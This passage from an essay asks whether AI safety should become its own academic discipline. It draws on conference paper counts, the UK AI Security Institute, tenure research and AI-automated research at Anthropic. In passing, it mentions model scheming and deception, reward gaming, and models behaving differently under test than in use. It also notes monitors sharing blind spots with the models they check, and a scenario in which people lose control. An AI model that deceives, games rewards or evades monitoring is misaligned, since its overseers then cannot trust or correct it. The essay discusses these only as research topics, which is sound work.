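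These would probably help students, but half a teaching post is only enough for a few courses. Enrollment in the other ten or so courses helps to justify posts in psychology and linguistics, as is usual for interdisciplinary degrees in American colleges.

### Safety papers at machine-learning conferences

AI safety's likeliest host is machine learning. A 2026 count of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, shows how far the two have already merged. It covers all 55,794 papers the conferences have accepted since 2019. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of seventeen topics and scored how central safety was to the paper.

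| Conference year | Classed as AI safety | Proportion of the total | Total accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

Safety's share grew the most in 2024, the first full year of conference papers written after ChatGPT made language models famous, and it has grown every year since.

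The compilers separately searched the full text of the safety papers for known safety organisations and funders, and used a language model to check each match. Mila, the Quebec institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, led 46 papers, almost as many as MATS, although the criteria for crediting a paper to Mila were looser than those for companies. OpenAI had at least one researcher on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51, both fewer than Google DeepMind.

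Dedicated safety organisations and funders account for a falling share of this work. They were linked to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 16 percent of those in 2026. The compilers think they missed about a tenth of the links, which would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent. Nine papers are too few to give a reliable share for 2019, but the number of papers without such links has clearly grown, from 4 to about 800.

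The field's main patron also matters less here than in the field as a whole. Of about 2,300 papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, about twelve times as many as acknowledge the next foundation, the Long-Term Future Fund, but only 5 percent of the total. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding safety research, the nonprofits would be in serious trouble, but most of the people who wrote these papers would probably keep their jobs.

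### How far to trust the count

A language model that sees only a title and an abstract will make mistakes. But even if all nine papers it labelled as safety in 2019 were errors, it would have wrongly labelled only one paper in 300 that year. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be errors, so false safety labels can't by themselves explain the rise.

It is harder to rule out that some of the growth comes from a change in how authors write. Once safety became fashionable, researchers with a method for making models follow instructions had a reason to mention safety in the abstract. The classifying model would then have counted a paper as safety research that it would have put under general capabilities in 2019. Reading a sample of full papers from each year would show how much of the growth came from this change. The compilers also did not try to score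 how much a paper matters to the gravest risks.

Under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, much of the ethics and fairness class would also count as safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026) treats published research as showing how researchers define safety in practice, so it counts safety and ethics papers separately and checks whether their abstracts mention harm to people, engage with race or name Black communities. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, with about 53,000 from machine-learning conferences and only 1,708 from conferences on ethics and society.

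That gap of thirty-one to one resembles the imbalance between psychology and anthropology, whose main American associations have about 118,000 and 10,000 members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies how closely safety and ethics researchers collaborate. It uses three conferences that specialise in safety or ethics, which cover ethics and society, fairness and accountability, and security. Someone who studies whether future models will deceive their makers doesn't fit neatly into any of them and will probably submit to a machine-learning conference instead.

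### What machine learning rewards

Four of the seventeen topics make up 73 percent of the safety papers: interpretability (657 papers), training models to behave as intended (457), resistance to malicious inputs (298), and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Researchers can run experiments on all four with models that anyone can download, and report the result as a number that another group can try to beat. Some of these topics also mattered to machine learning researchers with no interest in the dangers of advanced AI. For example, an engineer who wants a reliable image classifier cares about resistance to malicious inputs, which was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

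Other topics hardly appear. The last column of the next table is a rough guess.

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Who else might take it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | Psychology, for the design of experiments |
| Agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal agent would reason and choose | 27 | Mathematics, philosophy, economics |
| Policy and governance | 26 | Law, political science |
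| Control, or limiting the harm a model can do even if it is working against its users | 9 | Computer security |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | Economics, foresight |
| Model organisms, which are models given a flaw on purpose so that researchers can study it | 5 | No obvious candidate |
| Biological risk | 3 | Biology, public health |
| The welfare of AI systems | 2 | Philosophy |

A topic can have a low count for reasons other than reviewers disliking it. Lawyers who write about AI rules send their work to law journals. Control and model organisms became distinct topics only around 2023, and much of the work on them happens at companies and nonprofits, where people can get a job or a grant without a conference paper. The classifier also gives each paper only one topic, so it probably lists some control research under monitoring, which has 53 papers.

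Comparing rejected papers with accepted ones would give better evidence. ICLR makes most of its rejected submissions public, so someone could run the same classifier on them and see whether, say, papers on deception fare worse than papers on interpretability with similar clarity scores. If they do, machine learning reviewers are probably reshaping the field as Gentner thought psychologists were reshaping cognitive science, by asking everyone for the same kind of evidence.

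"Concrete Problems in AI Safety," an early statement of the field's problems, set out five in 2016: avoiding harmful side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising it when people can check only some of its work, letting it explore safely, and making it cope with conditions unlike its training. The third is now the topic of scalable oversight, which has 164 papers. Machine-learning researchers study the fifth constantly, mostly without calling it safety. None of the seventeen topics is named after the other three, though papers on gaming rewards are probably counted under training.

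Questions that need several disciplines at once are the most at risk of having no academic home. One example is whether a company has shown that a new model is safe enough to release. A statistician can assess how much the tests prove, and a machine-learning researcher can assess whether the model might behave differently in tests than in use. A lawyer can say who would be liable, and a sociologist can study whether the company's managers listen to bad news. Each can publish their part of the answer in their own field's journals, but none of their departments would reward them for combining the parts.

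### When absorption is a success

A field's founders usually want their questions answered and may not mind which department does the work. Gentner credits cognitive science with making psychology far more interesting, because psychologists can now propose theories of what happens in the mind and model it in detail. The behaviourists who once dominated American psychology discouraged this. Abburu and Mukherjee see no reason to apologise for cognitive science's merger with psychology, because the larger community still pursues the original goal of understanding the mind. Cooper suggested that cognitive psychology was turning into cognitive science, which would make it hard to say which had absorbed the other.

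AI safety could gain in the same way. Machine learning has the students, professors and salaries, and an engineer who learned in a doctoral programme to look for deception may do more good inside a company than a specialist the engineers never meet. If the work became routine, researchers might stop calling it safety, and counts like the one above would show a decline. Bender makes this point about anthropology, saying that people forget where an idea came from once another field fully accepts it.

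The case against absorption is that valuable parts of the field may be lost. In *Becoming cognitive science*, Goldstone (2019) called the field "fragile and perhaps inherently unstable" and thought that its looming absorption by psychology would deprive researchers of the benefits of comparing very different kinds of mind. *A Cognitive Reformation* likewise argues that a mixture of disciplines matters because it can produce new ideas, models and methods. The clearest loss is anthropology. None of the 33 degrees in the audit required a course in it, so a student can graduate in cognitive science without learning how much minds vary between cultures.

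The absorbing discipline can also drop the idea that made a field distinctive. The New Savanna blog post *What happened to cognitive science?* (2024) observes that literary critics who adopted cognitive science have abandoned any reference to computation, the field's founding idea.

Absorption into machine learning is riskier for AI safety than absorption into psychology was for cognitive science. Psychologists and cognitive scientists both want to understand the mind, and the political scientists who took over the study of deterrence did not sell missiles. Machine-learning researchers mostly want to make systems more capable, and many of the best-paid ones work for companies that sell them. Research that makes a model more reliable serves both capability and safety, but research that gives a reason to delay a model serves only safety. This second kind is the most likely to be missing if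 reviewers, employers and students all come from machine learning.

Machine learning researchers do take up some questions that they have no commercial reason to ask. The number of papers on scheming and deception rose from almost none to 34, and interpretability became the largest topic although few customers ask for it. The safest reading is that absorption preserves safety questions that researchers can settle by experiment on available models, and threatens those that depend on judgement, secret evidence or several disciplines.

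Cognitive scientists have proposed modest ways to keep a larger discipline from crowding out the others. Gentner wanted reviewers to stop demanding experiments on people, and review boards to include members from every contributing discipline. Similarly, a machine-learning conference could accept a good argument about safety that has no benchmark results, and let a statistician or a lawyer help judge it. Editors can also invite work that the larger discipline neglects, as those of *Topics in Cognitive Science* do, but they have to keep doing so as long as that discipline remains larger.

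## Whether AI safety needs to become a discipline

Giving AI safety its own departments, degrees and job market would be one way to protect the safety questions that machine-learning researchers neglect. The case for doing so depends on four claims: that AI safety will need research capacity for decades, that university departments renew that capacity more reliably than grants, companies or government institutes do, that there is time to build the departments, and that becoming a discipline would not divert the field from its aims.

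If each of the four claims has a 70 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 24 percent. But the claims about need and time are closely linked, because a world that still needs safety researchers in 2050 is very probably one in which universities had time to train some. If those two claims are either both true or both false, the chance rises to 34 percent.

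### How long the work will last

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave a well-known version of the short view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do AI researchers' work by about 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies and might make a decade's progress in a year. If he is right, the most important safety research has to happen before or during that year, and a professor appointed in 2035 will be too late to contribute to it.

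Anthropic has described a similar possibility. In its most extreme scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, AI systems improve themselves at a pace limited only by the supply of computing power. Anthropic is least certain whether anyone could solve alignment in that case. It fears that rare faults would compound, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lost control.

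In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. However quickly new methods are invented, they can be adopted only as fast as people and organisations change. Factories, for example, took about forty years to reorganise around electric power. Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025). He thinks no technical breakthrough will finish the work of making AI safe, because safety depends on institutions that keep doing their jobs.

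AI's abilities have grown quickly since both essays appeared, which supports the view that powerful systems will arrive soon. This growth is weaker evidence about how long safety research will be needed. The first atomic bombs took about three years to build, but governments have needed people who understand deterrence for the eighty years since.

The need for an AI safety discipline would end early if AI caused a catastrophe, or if AI systems did safety research so well that nobody had to check their work. The chance of catastrophe is the strongest reason to hesitate over creating university departments, because money spent on a professorship can't also fund work that might prevent a disaster in 2029.

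### Jerry Jacobs's case for departments

In a talk to the National Research Council, *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities*, Jacobs (2013) argued that departments suit slow research because the job market a discipline controls partly shelters its members from competition. A student will spend years learning a difficult technique if outsiders can't easily take the jobs that use it, and a professor with such a job can pursue an idea that has no immediate use. Members still compete with one another for students, posts and fame, which Jacobs thinks keeps them from becoming complacent.

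Research centres rarely offer this protection. The top 25 American research universities had more than a hundred centres each on average, and many of the centres depended on grants. Deans typically plan about five years ahead. Jacobs cites a study by Roger Geiger and Creso Sá which found that Duke University did not renew most of its interdisciplinary initiatives after five years, a period in which hardly any doctoral students could have applied, enrolled and graduated.

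Centres can also multiply while remaining separate. Pennsylvania State University had 21 centres for homeland security alone, on subjects from hacking to indoor air. AI safety could easily end up with a separate centre for each funder's interest.

The Duke figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because universities often set up initiatives as experiments, and closing most of them may be good management, as Jacobs partly concedes. A fairer comparison would follow departments and centres founded in the same year and count how many of each survived.

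A bigger difficulty is that Jacobs was defending the old disciplines against plans to reorganise universities around interdisciplinary subjects, not recommending new ones. He also thinks most interdisciplinary subjects are too narrow for their own departments. His example of a successful narrow subject is behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain economic choices. Daniel Kahneman won a Nobel Prize for work on it in 2002, yet when Jacobs spoke, the American Economic Association listed it only as one of 891 sub-specialties, below 20 main domains and 134 specialty areas.

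AI safety is more like behavioural economics or demography than like economics. Jacobs's evidence therefore supports permanent posts for safety researchers in computer science, philosophy or law, with a centre to bring them together. Jacobs argues that any viable interdisciplinary arrangement needs "a firm disciplinary foundation". These posts would supply the field with new researchers at much lower cost than new departments would, though the host departments would still choose whom to hire.

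Jacobs also expects interdisciplinary fields that thrive to develop their own meetings, journals and specialties, and sometimes departments. AI safety might become a discipline in this way without anyone deciding it should, or it might split first. Nanotechnology had more than 75 journals by 2013, and some scholars who study publication patterns thought it was dividing into at least four fields.

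### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best example of research capacity outside universities. By 2026, less than three years after it began, it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for a new head. The institute gives its budget as £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

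The money has paid for useful work. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in AI models before their release. Other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, the institute's free software for evaluating models. No university could have built a department that large in the same time.

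The institute grew this quickly partly because it was excused from the usual hiring rules. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, but leading AI researchers expect to start within about a week of applying. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the Commission let the institute hire a limited number of specialists without such a competition, as long as they passed several technical and behavioural interviews.

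Such exceptions are meant to give departments scarce skills "for a fixed period". The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing as a 24-month temporary appointment, half the length of a four-year British doctorate.

People may also leave sooner. An institute advertisement reposted by Jobs Radar lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, which is good pay for government but modest compared with AI companies. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* adds that rigid promotion rules frustrate technical staff, and that slow security clearance can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long out of classified discussions.

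The institute relies on others to train replacements for the people it loses. Its leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the University of Oxford and the intelligence agency GCHQ. It awards no degrees, but it supports training elsewhere through the Alignment Project, which has given more than £27 million to over sixty research teams. Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist, said in a statement quoted by the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg that alignment research was not moving fast enough to keep up with AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute against becoming a research funder, to protect its technical staff from overwork. If it took that advice, the field would lose the institute's main contribution to training people elsewhere.

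The institute also depends on goodwill, because it cannot legally compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from it until US agencies finished their own reviews, and its access resumed only after 17 days. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, lists the lack of a legal right to see models among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. This is not an argument for academic departments, though, since professors have even less access.

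Departments do have an advantage when a government changes its mind, because a minister can redirect an institute with a letter but would find it much harder to redirect every computer science department in the country. In July 2025 the technology secretary wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposing that it turn towards defence and national security. In a later answer to a worried member of the House of Lords, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), a minister said the changes would build on the institute's strengths.

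Departments are better at replacing people who leave but harder to direct, while an institute can assemble a team faster and get closer to the newest models. A country that wanted both sets of advantages would fund the institute and the universities that supply its researchers.

### Whether there is time

Earlier fields took roughly a decade to establish themselves, even with help. Strategic management got its own journal eleven years after accreditors required the course, and medical ethics took about as long to become a standard course in American medical schools.

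A university that approved an AI safety department in 2027 might hire its first professors in 2028, admit doctoral students in 2029 and award its first doctorates in 2034. If some of those graduates became professors, their own students would begin graduating around 2040.

AI is changing much faster than that. The British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. At that rate, task length would double twelve times during a five-year doctorate, growing from one hour at enrolment to about 4,000 hours, or two working years, by graduation. So long an extrapolation is unreliable, but a thesis topic chosen in 2029 could be out of date long before the student finished.

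The best figures on AI's share of AI research come from one company, Anthropic. In September 2026 its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track that share. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff carry out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" means that AI does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously,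 but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

Claude helped to mark its own work, which is a weakness. But a generous marker would probably have been generous about February too, so generous marking can't easily explain the increase.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26 percent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only 35 percent faster. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's risk report for August said the company's research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast.

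If this pace continues, new departments will come too late for the most important decisions of the next few years. That would change if companies or governments slowed AI down. Anthropic has said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development so that alignment research can catch up, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a coordinated slowdown or pause. A pause of several years would make new doctoral programmes much more valuable, but the pause might be wasted if nobody had prepared people to use it.

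Existing departments can act sooner than new ones. A tenured statistician who takes up safety testing in 2027 can teach a course on it in 2028 without anyone having to approve a new discipline. The shortage of time is therefore a strong argument against creating new departments, but a much weaker one against adding courses and posts to existing ones.

### What automated research leaves for people to do

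A field's capacity has usually depended on how many trained people it had, because each experiment took someone's time, but AI systems now do much of that work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. If safety research follows the same pattern, a few people who know the subject well will be able to run experiments that used to need a laboratory.

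Someone still has to judge the value of the results. Suppose a group of ten finishes five studies a month and needs a day to check each one. If AI raises its output to 500 studies a month, checking them will take about 25 people working full time. Anthropic already has this problem with its own agents. Its monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of their work each week, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. Machines have to do the rest of the checking, and people have to judge whether the machines do it well. This is especially hard in safety research, because a model and the copy that checks it may share a blind spot.

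Human judgement may not stay ahead of AI's for long, either. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that used difficult moments from real research sessions, when a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If this continues, people may soon add little by choosing experiments.

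AI safety specialists will be needed longest where somebody has to answer for a decision. The parliamentary committee thinks that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which AI risks society accepts, with advice from researchers and academic institutions. A minister deciding whether a company may release a model needs advisers who understand the evidence and don't work for the company. An AI system could draft the advice, but the minister would still want someone who could tell whether to trust it.

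It isn't clear how people will learn to judge the results of automated research. Researchers have mostly acquired judgement by running experiments themselves, getting some wrong and having a supervisor explain why. A company has little reason to pay a beginner to do slowly what AI does quickly. Universities have a reason to let beginners do this work, because students enrol to learn, and a professor can set exercises with known answers. Automated research thus strengthens the case for departments as places to train people to judge results, even though it weakens the case for relying on them to produce results.

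### Proposals for an academic field

Several researchers have proposed building up the academic side of the field, but through different institutions. Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Machine behaviour* (2019) for a new field that would study AI systems somewhat as biologists study animals. Their main reason was that the people who study how these systems behave are mostly the engineers who built them, few of whom are trained to study behaviour. They wanted social scientists and biologists to join in.

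In *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed that safety research grow inside machine learning. They recommended the discipline's usual practices, such as working on tractable problems and measuring progress with benchmarks, because these had served it well. They also wanted researchers to avoid safety projects that mainly make models more capable. Their plan needs no new departments, but it makes safety research depend on what machine-learning reviewers like.

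Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI, made a narrower case in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He thought the field was short of people who could lead research, and that a doctorate was usually a better way to learn to develop and evaluate ideas than independent work or an engineering job. The automation of experiments strengthens his argument, because evaluating ideas is the part of the work AI has taken over least.

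One harsh objection applies to academic and non-academic research alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed and publish a paper. He thought the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. He also thought that paying celebrated scientists from other subjects to join would not help, because they had proved themselves in subjects where results quickly show who is right, and alignment may not be such a subject.

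Yudkowsky's own example weakens the idea that departments are to blame, because AI safety had none when he wrote. Fellows at nonprofits also need papers to get their next job. A discipline could make the habit worse, since its doctoral students would need publications to be hired and its journals would decide which ones counted. This happened in operations research after it gained departments.

### Tenure and unpopular conclusions

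Tenure is the best protection a university can offer, because it lets a professor work on something that may fail or reach a conclusion that funders dislike. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) records that in October 2026 former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave. A tenured professor with the same concerns about a company could give the same evidence and keep their job.

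In *Tenure and research trajectories* (2025), Giorgio Tripodi, Xiang Zheng and colleagues followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines to see whether tenure changes what professors do. Publication rates rose steeply and peaked just before tenure. Afterwards professors did more novel and risky work but wrote fewer highly cited papers. In subjects without laboratories, such as mathematics and sociology, they also published considerably less.

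AI safety would want roughly this from tenure, because a field with few settled methods needs people to try things that probably won't work. But these professors got that freedom only after years of publishing as fast as they could on whatever would impress a tenure committee, and some will have lost interest in anything else. Tenure also doesn't supply computing power or access to a company's models, so a professor who depends on a company for either still has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

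Tenure protects a professor of law or mathematics as much as it would protect a professor of AI safety. But a department of AI safety could decide for itself who deserved tenure, if it already had enough people who could judge the work.
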